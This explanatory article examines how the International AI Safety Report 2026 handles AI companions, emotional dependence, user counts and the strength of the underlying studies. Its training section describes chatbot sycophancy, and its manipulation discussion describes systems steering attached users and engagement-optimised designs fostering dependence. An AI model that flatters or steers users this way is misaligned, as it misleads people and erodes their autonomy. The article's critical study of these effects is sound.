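# AI companions and emotional dependence in the International AI Safety Report 2026

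## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what is an AI companion?

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to engage people emotionally, usually as a friend, partner or confidant. These products grew quickly during 2025. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in early 2026, surveys scientific evidence on AI companions, as well as on cyberattacks, biological weapons and the possibility that people lose control of advanced AI. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that some companion apps had tens of millions of users, and that some chatbot users had developed, or were at risk of developing, a pathological emotional dependence on chatbots.

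### Where the report comes from

The report grew out of the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries represented there, including China and the United States, agreed to support a shared scientific review of the most advanced AI systems. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) named Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, as chair. It specified that the review would summarise the best existing research rather than produce new findings, and would inform policy without recommending any. Bengio's team published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, the same month as a further summit in India.

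Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition. A team of a little over 30 people, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers, drafted the text and had full discretion over it. The other contributors included senior advisers and an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members gave only technical feedback. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated a representative to the panel. The United States did not; Bengio said it had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government behind the project or any individual contributor, including Bengio. Eighteen industry reviewers also commented, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, which all make general-purpose chatbots.

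So readers can fairly treat the passage on companions as the considered view of a large group of researchers, but not as the position of thirty governments.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It considers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what such systems can do. The 2025 report also addressed bias, environmental impact, copyright and privacy. The omission of privacy matters for AI companions because people tell them things they would tell few others, and what companies do with that information is outside the 2026 report's scope.

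Companions are a slightly odd fit for a report about frontier AI, since a chatbot needs no great skill in mathematics or biology to keep someone company. The report covers them because companies can build them on general-purpose models, and because Bengio and colleagues consider "systemic" risks, which result from the spread of capable AI across society and the economy, as well as misuse and malfunction. It discusses companions under risks to human autonomy, the capacity to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. The worry is that a person who comes to need a chatbot may lose some of that capacity. Companions are a small part of a very long report. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release from Bengio's office announcing the report, lists six highlights, including mathematical ability, deepfakes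 and biological misuse, but does not list companions among them.

The passage on companions is also limited to evidence published before December 2025. That cut-off is early for companions because they had only recently become popular and, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, little research had followed users over long periods. Studies from 2026 may strengthen or weaken the warning. In keeping with the 2023 terms, the report makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes measures that other researchers have proposed, such as teaching people to use AI tools well, and leaves the choice to governments.

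### How a chatbot becomes a companion

A chatbot is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. After "I had an awful day at", for example, a model will assign a high probability to "work" or "school" and a tiny one to "because". Software picks one of the likelier words or fragments, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

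Those probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, much of the material from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't work well as a companion. It might follow a sad message with another sad message or the next paragraph of a novel, so developers train it further. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge candidate replies, and the training makes the kind they prefer more probable. This later training produces much of a chatbot's patient, attentive manner. It also contributes to sycophancy, a tendency to give replies that please the user rather than replies that are accurate or good for the user.

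The model can therefore write "I missed you" simply because those words are a likely continuation of that kind of conversation. Between messages, the model typically does no computation for that user.

Turning such a model into a companion takes little extra engineering. The simplest persona is a block of written instructions that the company's software places before the conversation every time the model runs. The instructions might supply a name, an age, a sense of humour, a life history and a relationship to the user. Because the model continues text in keeping with what came before, it replies in that character's manner. A company can also train the model further on dialogues in the style it wants, so that the model stays in character with fewer instructions.

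Memory works in a similar way, though the word is a little misleading. A model's weights ordinarily stay the same however long a user talks to it, and it can take in only so much text at once, so an old conversation has no effect on a new one unless the software stores something from it. An app with memory saves facts and summaries in a database, such as that the user has a sister called Ana and a job interview on Thursday. When a new message arrives, the software looks up the relevant lines and adds them to the text that goes to the model. When the user opens the app on Friday, they find a question about the interview. This storage and retrieval can make the user feel that they matter to someone.

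In the simplest voice setup, one program transcribes the user's speech, the language model generates a reply, and another program reads it aloud. Some newer models take in and produce audio directly, which shortens the pauses and preserves tone of voice. Many apps also add a face or an animated body.

### Companions and general-purpose chatbots

Replika, which the company Luka opened to the public in 2017, is one of the oldest and best-known examples. A user creates a single companion, gives it a name and an appearance, and chooses the kind of relationship, such as a friendship or a romance. The app is designed for users to keep the same companion for months or years. Character.AI, founded by two former Google engineers and opened to the public in 2022, instead offers many characters. Users create them, often basing them on fictional figures or celebrities, and other users can talk to them.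 One person may use the site for an interactive adventure story, while another returns every night to the same character for comfort. Neither company appears on the report's list of industry reviewers.

Companies build general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for many tasks, including drafting letters, explaining homework and writing code. Some people also use them for company, often without having planned to. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people unintentionally formed relationships with such systems while using them for work. General-purpose chatbots and AI companions are built for different purposes, but the technical difference is small, since a general-purpose chatbot can also have a stored memory, a voice and an adjustable personality.

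The report defines AI companions by their design rather than by how people use them. The main text describes them as "chatbots designed to engage emotionally with users, often through adopting intimate social roles". The glossary describes a system "designed to simulate personal relationships with users", perhaps to offer emotional support. "Simulate" implies that the relationship isn't genuine, a question the main text leaves open. Under either definition, someone who opens Character.AI once as a joke is using an AI companion, but someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening as if to a spouse is not.

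That definition works for describing products, and lawmakers who want to regulate them need something like it, but it is a poor guide to who is at risk. A count of companion users will include many people with no emotional attachment to a chatbot and leave out some with a strong one. The definition also makes it easy to combine figures that describe different products. The report's tens of millions of users are users of companion apps, while its most exact figures on emotional attachment come from OpenAI's data on ChatGPT. Multiplying the two would give a number of dependent companion users that no study supports.

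### Correlation and randomised trials

The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the evidence on AI companions mixed. Some studies link heavy use to greater loneliness, while others find that chatbots relieve it. The findings may differ partly because the studies are of different kinds.

Suppose a survey finds that people who talk to a chatbot every day score 50 on a 100-point loneliness scale, while everyone else scores 40. Daily use and loneliness are then correlated, which means only that they go together. It is tempting to conclude that the chatbot adds ten points of loneliness. But lonely people may take up chatbots because they are lonely, and a divorce or a move to a new city may bring on both the loneliness and the chatbot. Say that the daily users would have scored 52 had they never opened the app. The gap in the survey then breaks down like this:

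observed gap (10) = effect of the chatbot (−2) + difference that existed anyway (12)

Suppose a chatbot makes its users slightly less lonely, but a survey still shows them to be much lonelier than other people. Someone might wrongly conclude that the chatbot made them lonely, and nothing in the survey would reveal the mistake. Bengio and colleagues cite studies suggesting that existing vulnerabilities do tend to drive heavier AI use. That would produce a correlation between heavy use and poor mental health even if chatbots harmed no one.

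A randomised trial deals with the 12. Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign each one either to use a chatbot for the next month or to go without. Because the assignment doesn't depend on how lonely anyone is, the recently divorced and the newly arrived are spread across both groups, which start out alike on average. If the groups are large enough, a clear gap between them at the end of the month is due to the chatbot.

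Trials have their own weaknesses. A month may be too short for dependence to form, and people who use an app because a researcher asked them to may differ from those who seek one out. The result also depends on what the comparison group does, since a chatbot might compare well with sitting alone and badly with phoning a friend. Researchers can give people a chatbot, but participants often decide how many hours to spend on it. If the heaviest users end up the loneliest, that finding is a correlation with the same problems as survey data, even though it comes from a randomised experiment.

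## What does the report say about companions and emotional dependence?

Bengio and colleagues discuss AI companions mainly in a section called "Risks to human autonomy". A box in that section covers companions, and the text before it covers emotional dependence on chatbots of any kind. A separate section on influence and manipulation returns to both subjects, and the executive summary has one sentence on companions. These passages don't quite agree on who is harmed, what the harm is or how good the evidence is, which matters because many readers will see only the summary.

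Most of the autonomy section is about thinking skills. One study it cites found that clinicians had become about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided three months after AI support was introduced. In another, a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The reason for grouping emotional dependence with these findings isn't obvious.

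### Why dependence comes under autonomy

The link is in how Bengio and colleagues divide autonomy into authenticity, agency and competence. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own, not produced by manipulation or deception. Agency means having the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports the other two.

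Suppose a man decides to spend fewer evenings on his phone and more with his brother. If he really wants this, the decision is authentic. If his brother lives nearby and is free on Thursdays, he has the agency to carry it out. He also needs the competence to plan the visit and to leave the house even if his AI companion messages him.

Emotional dependence appears under the heading "Self-regulation and wellbeing", so it is primarily a problem of competence. But the definition goes beyond competence to include intense emotional need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and habits of thought and feeling such as self-deception and persistent negative feelings. These symptoms can easily be matched to the parts of autonomy, though Bengio and colleagues don't do so. Craving makes self-regulation harder. A person who submits to someone else's wishes has less agency. Self-deception threatens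 authenticity, because people who mislead themselves about why they keep returning to an app may not know what they want from it.

On this view, heavy use alone isn't a loss of autonomy. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night but enjoys it and could stop has lost very little autonomy, less than someone who talks to it half as much but wants to stop and can't. Counting hours or messages would wrongly suggest that the first person had lost more.

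The definition comes from a 2022 psychology paper by Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues, which validated a questionnaire on affective dependence in general. The definition is a sensible starting point, but some of the studies of chatbot users that the section cites did not measure dependence in that sense, and OpenAI's data concern emotional attachment.

The box on companions is less negative than the definition. Bengio and colleagues note that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building people's confidence and encouraging them to make their own choices. For example, a friend who persuades you to apply for a better job can leave you freer. So relying on someone can't be the whole problem, and companions might sometimes do the same good. The report places companions in "a more ambiguous space". Some users find the experience meaningful, but researchers dispute whether it amounts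 to a genuine relationship. Bengio and colleagues are concerned that companions could affect people's beliefs or social surroundings in ways that "unduly limit" independent decisions, for instance by encouraging addictive behaviour. There is no test for when a limit becomes undue, so it is hard to tell a harmful companion from a merely absorbing one.

The manipulation section adds that if users grow more attached to AI systems and ask them for more advice, the systems' influence over them could grow too. A dependent user would be easier to steer, which directly threatens authenticity. Bengio and colleagues list dependence among the harms that occur unintentionally, unlike a criminal's use of AI to persuade someone to hand over their savings.

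### Which wording does the evidence support?

| Where the statement appears | Who it concerns | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | "A small share" of companion users | They show patterns of increased loneliness and reduced social engagement |
| Key points of the autonomy section | Frequent users of companions | "Some studies" report more loneliness and less social interaction; the evidence is early-stage and mixed |
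| Box on companions | Heavy users of companions | Some studies associate heavy use with loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with people; others find relief or no measurable effect |
| Main text of the autonomy section | "A subset" of chatbot users | They have developed, or are at risk of developing, "pathological" emotional dependence |
| Manipulation section | "Some users", in a sentence about companion apps | They have developed "strong emotional dependence" |

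The executive summary's claim is one of the hardest of these to support, although it sounds the most modest because it limits the problem to a small share of users. To find out what share of companion users became lonelier, researchers would need a representative sample of those users, measurements from before and after they started using the app, and an agreed threshold for how much change counts.

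An association between heavy use and loneliness isn't enough to work out that share. Suppose 100 heavy users score an average of 5 points higher than light users on a 100-point loneliness scale. All 100 might be 5 points lonelier, or ten might be 50 points lonelier and the other 90 no different. The average gap is the same in both cases, but the share affected is 100% in the first and 10% in the second.

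The autonomy section gives an exact share, OpenAI's 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, but that figure measures emotional attachment to ChatGPT, not loneliness among companion users. "A small share" may just be cautious wording meant to avoid alarming people, but it has no visible source as a claim about numbers.

The key points are better supported because they attribute the pattern to "some studies", limit it to frequent users and note that the evidence is mixed. The box's phrase "associated with" is better still, because "increased loneliness" can suggest that researchers watched people become lonelier. The box therefore has the best sentence to quote on loneliness.

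The statement about pathological dependence is harder to judge. A handful of cases would make up "a subset", and the statement also counts people who are only "at risk". But "pathological" implies something like an illness, and the sources cited alongside it don't include a clinical assessment of chatbot users. They are OpenAI's figure on attachment, a study that found a correlation between indicators of dependence and high usage, and the paper that supplies the definition. Attachment may be harmless, and a correlation with usage doesn't show when a strong need becomes a disorder.

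The section cites a better source for the claim elsewhere. Laestadius and colleagues studied mental health harms from emotional dependence on Replika. Their work supports the statement that some people have had a harmful dependence on a chatbot, but it can't establish how common that is.

The report's strongest wording on dependence is in its manipulation section, where Bengio and colleagues write that multiple studies have found that products optimised for engagement, such as some companions, "can foster psychological dependence". They cite three papers for this causal claim. One is a call for research on whether ChatGPT can be addictive. Another is the study that linked indicators of dependence to heavy use of ChatGPT. Only De Freitas and colleagues, who examined users' reactions to an update of Replika, studied a companion app. The claim may well be true, but "may foster" would have fitted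 these sources better.

### The sources on heavy use

The box's statement about heavy companion use has five citations, but they support it less strongly than they appear to.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 people who regularly used AI companions. The box's chart of why people keep using companions also comes from this survey. Enjoyment and curiosity rank ahead of passing time, reducing stress and seeking companionship. A survey like this can show only a correlation between heavy use and loneliness.

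Fang and colleagues ran a randomised trial, but their participants used ChatGPT. In *Supportive? Addictive? Abusive? How AI companions affect our mental health* (2025), a news feature in *Nature*, David Adam pointed out that ChatGPT's maker doesn't market it as a companion. The trial's finding on heavy use may therefore not apply to an app like Replika. Adam also reported that finding as a correlation, so it has the same limits as the survey's.

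Laestadius and colleagues did a qualitative study using grounded theory, a method in which researchers build categories from what people say or write instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance. The method is well suited to learning what dependence is like and how it might do harm, but not to measuring how often dependence happens.

The other two citations are Adam's feature and an editorial in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on the emotional risks of companions. Both are reasonable reading for a policymaker, but neither is a new study. Adam's feature describes the survey and the trial, so counting citations counts that research twice.

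All three people who wrote the survey also worked on the trial. The same eleven people wrote up the trial and wrote the study that Bengio and colleagues cite for the correlation between high usage and indicators of dependence. According to Adam, the team worked with OpenAI. Much of the quantitative evidence for concern therefore comes from one collaboration, and agreement among its papers is less reassuring than agreement between separate teams would be. This is not a reason to reject the results, and a company has little obvious interest in finding that its heaviest users are lonelier.

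The box also cites few studies on the other side. It cites De Freitas and colleagues and, again, Laestadius and colleagues for the finding that chatbots can reduce loneliness. Citing the Replika study on both sides isn't necessarily a mistake, since an app could comfort someone and still leave them distressed when they try to give it up. The box cites a randomised trial by Guingrich and Graziano for the finding of no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health. That trial used a companion chatbot, so it matches the product in question more closely than the worrying trial does.

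Bengio and colleagues conclude that the impact seems to depend on the user, the chatbot's design and how people use it. That is probably right, but so far it is mostly a list of things to investigate.

### Evidence gaps and proposed remedies

The first gap that Bengio and colleagues identify is that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people's dealings with AI and find it hard to measure. The scheme of authenticity, agency and competence helps a reader see what might go wrong, but it doesn't provide a way to score autonomy. Studies therefore tend to measure related things, such as loneliness, time spent with other people or emotional dependence, and leave open what these imply for someone's capacity to run their own life.

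Second, companies hold the records of what people say to chatbots and companions, and outside researchers see little of them. This limits independent checks on how the products affect people in ordinary use. For example, OpenAI has the conversations behind its figure on emotional attachment, and it decided what to publish.

Third, there are few long-term studies, so cumulative effects are largely unknown. Bengio and colleagues mention the trial by Guingrich and Graziano as an early example of the research that is needed. They also warn policymakers that it can be difficult to tell a short-term adjustment from a lasting change. For example, a study that ends in April can't show whether a person who talks to a new app for hours in March will be bored with it by May or will have stopped calling their friends.

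The International AI Safety Report 2026 also raises the possibility that many small losses of individual autonomy could add up across economic and political systems until they affect whole societies. It describes this as highly speculative and notes that methods for detecting it are lacking. The autonomy section gives children surprisingly little attention, mentioning them only in connection with education, where early use of AI may influence the skills and habits they develop. It doesn't discuss whether companions affect children differently from adults.

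Most of the section's proposed remedies address automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated outputs too readily, and have almost nothing to do with companions. Bengio and colleagues suggest making people more accountable for decisions, designing systems that keep users mentally engaged, and having organisations test employees or run "reliance drills" to check for over-reliance. For example, a hospital can test whether its doctors still find tumours without the software. Such tests don't suit companions, because no employer can run a drill for someone who uses one outside work, and emotional dependence wouldn't show up as a wrong answer.

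The remaining proposal is AI literacy, meaning people's ability to use AI tools effectively and to their own benefit. This could help someone who believes that a chatbot remembers them fondly between messages, but it would do less for someone who knows the companion is software and still misses it. According to the manipulation section, there is also limited evidence that AI literacy reduces manipulative effects.

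That section comes closer to a remedy for dependence. It discusses training models to promote users' autonomy or wellbeing, which is difficult because what people want in the moment, such as another hour of conversation, may conflict with what they say they want after reflection, such as a more fulfilling life. Training a model on what users want in the moment will tend to make the product more absorbing, while a developer who trains it on their reflective preferences has to find out what those are for each user and may have to frustrate them now. Bengio and colleagues add that measures against manipulation will probably also restrict some beneficial emotional uses of AI.

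The closest thing to a proposal in the box is a call by some researchers for more work on "socioaffective alignment", which refers to how an AI system behaves over extended interactions with a user. This is a research programme, and the box includes no measure that governments could take on companions this year.

### How newspapers reported it

The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026) put companions fourth among its seven takeaways. It quoted Bengio as saying that their use and the attachment they generate had "spread like wildfire". The article said that a subset of users "are developing" pathological dependence, but the original wording also covers people who are only at risk of developing it. The article also dropped "potentially" from OpenAI's finding about heightened emotional attachment. Both small changes make the evidence sound firmer.

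*Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, an article in the Irish Examiner, matches the report on cause and effect. It states that there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause mental health problems, and explains the narrower concern that people with existing problems may use AI more heavily and see their symptoms worsen.

The Irish Examiner's article *People more lonely and using AI chatbots as companions, says report* opened by saying that using AI as a companion "is making some more lonely" and reducing their social interaction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't claim that. The closest passage is a sentence in the executive summary, which says that a small share of users "show patterns of increased loneliness". This is easy to read as a causal claim because the summary leaves out the word "associated" and the studies that found the opposite.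 The article also quoted the sentence about strong emotional dependence, which comes from the manipulation section and lacks the box's account of mixed findings.

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* gives a more careful summary. It says that some companion products "may foster" psychological dependence and that evidence on their psychological effects is early-stage. This wording is more cautious than the report sentence it paraphrases, and closer to the evidence.

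### Has a later update changed the findings?

There is no sign of an update that revises the February 2026 edition's findings on companions. Bengio's team does publish updates between full editions because, as Bengio explained in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (2025), AI was moving too quickly for one publication a year. But both 2025 updates came out before the February 2026 edition. The first, in October, focused on capabilities and their implications for risks such as biological misuse and cyberattacks. The second, which the Australian government published as *Second key update* (2025), followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

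Bengio has since co-chaired an assessment by a separate United Nations panel, which may cover some of the same ground. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) says that on 1 July 2026 the panel published preliminary findings in seven areas, one of which includes autonomy and child safety. These findings do not amend the February report.

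## How many people use AI companions, and how many become dependent?

The evidence supports the claim that AI companions have tens of millions of users, but it is older and more limited than the claim's wording suggests. Dependence is much harder to count. The closest available figure is OpenAI's 0.15% for attachment to ChatGPT, which small errors in detection could change greatly.

### Where "tens of millions" comes from

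Bengio and colleagues write in their box on companions that some of these products "now have tens of millions of active users", citing three papers. Two repeat numbers from the press, and the third estimates website traffic.

The papers also count different things. A registered user is anyone who has ever opened an account, including people who tried the app once years ago. A monthly active user has opened the app in the past month, and a daily active user has opened it that day. A company could truthfully report 30 million registered users, 3 million monthly users and 500,000 daily users for the same app.

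*Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) reports that Replika has over 30 million users, but these are registered users. According to *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024), Replika claimed 10 million users that year and only "millions" of monthly active users. The two totals are hard to reconcile, and neither shows that tens of millions of people use Replika in a given month.

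Character.AI had over 20 million monthly active users in October 2024, according to a New York Times figure cited by Lee and Joseph (2025) in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*.

In *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025) used SimilarWeb, a web analytics service, to study 110 platforms. ("Parasocial" describes a one-sided relationship.) They separated romantic and sexual companion sites from "mixed-use" platforms, which combine purposes such as emotional support, coaching and romance.

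| Product | Count | Unit | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Over 30 million | Registered users | August 2024 | Liu and colleagues |
| Replika | "Millions" | Monthly active users | 2024 | *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* |
| Character.AI | Over 20 million | Monthly active users | October 2024 | Lee and Joseph |
| Romantic and sexual companion sites | About 29 million | Unique web visitors a month | January–March 2025 | Qian and colleagues |
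| Mixed-use platforms | About 13 million | Unique web visitors a month | January–March 2025 | Qian and colleagues |
| Snapchat's built-in chatbot | About 150 million | People who engage with it | Not stated | Qian and colleagues |

Character.AI alone has 20 million users, more than the 13 million visitors that Qian and colleagues report for all mixed-use platforms, including Character.AI. The most likely reason is that they mostly had data on websites and so missed many people who use phone apps.

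Visits are an even worse guide to the number of users, because people return to some sites far more often than others. Visitors to mixed-use platforms visited about 16 times a month, while visitors to romantic and sexual sites visited about three times. Mixed-use platforms therefore had roughly 208 million monthly visits and romantic and sexual sites roughly 87 million, although the romantic and sexual sites had more than twice as many visitors. Confusion between visits and people may also explain why *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* gives Character.AI 215.2 million "users" in July 2024, ten times the number in the New York Times.

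About 150 million of Snapchat's 850 million users engage with its chatbot, more than all the other entries in the table combined. But the chatbot is part of an app that people open to message their friends, and many of the 150 million may have asked it one question out of curiosity.

Tens of millions of users is a safe figure for companion apps taken together. The three papers' only examples of a single app with that many active users are Character.AI, which barely qualifies, and Snapchat, which is a doubtful case. The team's October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), worded the claim better, stating that some services "report having" tens of millions of active users.

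The counts are also a little old to support the word "now", since they date from 2024 and early 2025. More than half of Character.AI's users were 24 or younger, according to SimilarWeb data that Lee and Joseph cite, and the company banned minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, so its audience may have shrunk since. But the number of products was rising fast. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, cites a count of 16 active apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025.

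### What adults and teenagers report

A representative survey avoids some of these problems because it counts people rather than accounts or visits. It can also include people who use ChatGPT for company and do not appear in a companion app's figures.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 (*Americans and AI 2026*). About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them every day. Ten percent of all adults used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (chart in Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so 4% is about 11 million people. Younger adults are well above the average, with about one in five of those under 30 getting emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they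 get emotional support*, 2026).

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, states that 14% of adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support. That figure appears to be the sum of two Pew figures, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship, which would count people who use chatbots for both twice. The combined share could be anywhere from 10%, if everyone who uses chatbots for companionship also uses them for support, to 14%, if nobody uses them for both.

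Reported use was much higher among British adults. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 2,028, and 33% said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them did so less than once a week, with 8% of the sample reporting weekly use and 4% daily use.

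In the same survey, 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and only 5% used a product designed for companionship. These must be shares of the 33%, not of all adults, since 68% is more than 33%. On that reading, fewer than 2% of British adults had used a dedicated companion in this way.

*Playing Games with My Heart* cites an even higher figure from a global survey in June 2025, in which 70.5% of respondents had used AI for emotional support. Countries probably don't differ by a factor of seven, so differences in the surveys' questions and samples must account for much of the gap. For example, a woman who asks ChatGPT how to word an apology to her sister might call that emotional support in one survey and a writing task in another. Pew's numbers are the best ones to quote for American adults because the sample was large and representative and the question separated support from companionship.

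The best recent source on teenagers is *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted in autumn 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. It also found that 16% used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. About 21 million Americans are that age, so 12% is about 2.5 million. Only about half of parents said that their teenager used chatbots, compared with the 64% of teenagers who said they did.

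Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises families on technology, surveyed 1,060 US teenagers and found that 72% had tried AI companions and 52% used them regularly. These higher figures don't necessarily contradict Pew's, because Common Sense Media asked about a type of product, while Pew asked about particular uses of chatbots. A boy who argues with a cartoon villain on Character.AI has tried a companion, but he may not think of it as conversation or support. In Pew's survey, 47% of teenagers had used chatbots for fun or entertainment, and much of the 72% could be play of this kind.

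### Why people start, and why they stay

The report's chart of motives comes from a survey by Liu and colleagues, who recruited 404 participants through an online research platform. All were English-speaking adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for at least a month. Nearly 94% lived in the United States and about 60% were men. The most common products were Snapchat's chatbot (32%), Character.AI (30%) and Replika (23%). Most participants usually spent half an hour or less at a time, with 35% spending less than 15 minutes and 43% spending between 15 and 30. About 1% had sessions of more than four hours.

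The most common reason for starting was curiosity about the technology, at 31%, followed by entertainment at 26% and creative activities at 18%. Companionship was at 12%. The most common reason for continuing was entertainment, at 24%, compared with 21% for curiosity and 10% for companionship.

These percentages are probably shares of all responses, although the paper's text describes the 12% as a share of people. The paper's chart labels them as shares of responses, and the main reasons for starting add up to nearly 100%, as shares of responses should. Participants could tick several reasons, so if the average participant ticked two, 12% of responses would mean that about 24% of participants came for companionship. This correction doesn't change the ranking of motives, but it undermines the claim that only one user in eight was looking for company.

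Much of what people do on these apps is play. Lee and Joseph examined 2.1 million characters on Character.AI and conservatively estimated that about one in four was linked to a particular fandom, such as that of a game or television series. For many users, the hobby resembles writing fan fiction.

Motives can also change, so a person's reason for downloading an app is a weak clue to what they will later want from it. Liu and colleagues sorted their participants into seven groups by habits and personality. The largest group (23%) had low loneliness and strong social networks, and mostly started out of curiosity but continued for emotional support. A smaller group (11%) had high loneliness and little trust in others, and wanted companionship from the beginning.

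*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied a Reddit forum of the same name, where over 27,000 members discuss their relationships with chatbots. The study used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to answer a set of questions about each of the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. Some users had not been looking for a companion, and described bonds that grew out of creative projects or problem-solving. One woman announced her engagement to a chatbot called Kasper after five months of dating.

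In 10.2% of the posts, the relationship had begun unintentionally through practical use, and in 6.5% the person had set out to find an AI companion. The posts show that people sometimes form these bonds without planning to, which is all that Bengio and colleagues claim. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' conclusion that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally" is too strong, because about 83% of the posts fell into neither category, and deliberate searches made up about two in five of the rest.

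People named ChatGPT or other OpenAI systems in 36.7% of cases, Character.AI in 2.6% and Replika in 1.6%. Replika users have their own forum, which would lower its share here, but the gap is still large. General-purpose chatbots were also far more common than dedicated companions in the British survey.

The forum can't be used to estimate how common anything is among chatbot users. Its members joined because they had such a relationship, and the top-ranked posts are the ones that other members liked. The automatic labels are also not very reliable. When the researchers repeated the task with a second model, GPT-5-nano, the two models agreed only moderately. On questions that allowed several answers, both models chose about half of the labels that at least one of them chose.

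With those limits, the study found that 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependency, while 71% reported no negative effects. The 9.5% estimate could be too high or too low because the forum exists to support its members, who may admit dependence more readily among friends or play it down to protect the community from mockery.

### What counts as dependence?

The report's definition of emotional dependence derives from a questionnaire, the affective dependence scale of Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues. On such scales, people typically rate how well a series of statements describes them, and researchers add up the ratings. Researchers validate a scale by checking that answers to its items correlate with one another and that its scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts.

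The idea of craving applies easily to chatbots. Submission is harder to apply because a chatbot has no wishes to submit to, though it can produce messages that express wishes. Lee and Joseph describe earlier research in which Replika's model generated messages expressing worries, and some users felt that their seemingly troubled companion was a stressful new responsibility. Staying up late to comfort an app is arguably close to submission.

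Researchers who study chatbots have mostly used other questionnaires. Liu and colleagues adapted the Generalized Problematic Internet Use Scale, which covers problems such as losing control over one's use and feeling low when access is cut off. A newer questionnaire, the LLM-D12, separates dependence on a chatbot for tasks from dependence on it as a relationship. This is useful because a programmer who can't work without a chatbot has a different problem from a widower who can't sleep without one.

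Questionnaires depend on what people know and will admit about themselves, which is a particular weakness here because the definition of dependence includes self-deception. Someone who believes they could stop at any time will score low on loss of control, even if they have tried and failed.

In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the two groups with the highest scores for problematic use, out of seven, made up 32% of participants. This doesn't show that 32% of companion users are dependent, because the researchers grouped people by how they compared with one another, not by a clinical threshold, and some group will always have the highest scores. More than half of that 32% belonged to a group the researchers called "Fulfilled Dependent Users", who had below-average loneliness and adequate social lives. Persistent negative feelings, which are part of the report's definition, don't seem to describe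 them well.

Researchers can also study dependence by looking at what people write. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish emotional reliance, which means turning to an AI for support, from overreliance, which is reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy. They treat harm separately, because a person can rely on a chatbot too much without visible damage.

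The team listed 14 behaviours that might indicate overreliance. Human annotators looked for them in 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Harm was observable in 10.5% of the conversations.

Most of the distance between 63.2% and 9.8% is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that every turn had a 9.8% chance of containing one of the behaviours, independently of the others. The chance that a conversation with ten user turns contains at least one would be:

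1 − 0.902¹⁰ ≈ 64%

A long enough conversation will almost always contain at least one sign on the list, so a headline that "63% of conversations show signs of overreliance" would reflect the length of the conversations as much as the people in them. This calculation supports the argument by Nguyen and colleagues that developers should respond to recurring and combined patterns, not to a single sign.

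Human annotators can't read millions of conversations, so companies use automatic classifiers. Typically, a language model receives a message and a written description of the behaviour, then outputs yes or no depending on whether the message fits. Analysts then calculate the share of messages, conversations or users that received a yes. Nguyen and colleagues found that openly available models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one setup, though some behaviours occurred in so few users that the result may not hold for other people.

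A classifier can easily mistake role-play for a user's real feelings. "I can't live without you" may be a confession or a line the user wrote for a vampire character. Before starting, Nguyen and colleagues removed by hand 41 transcripts that consisted entirely of role-play.

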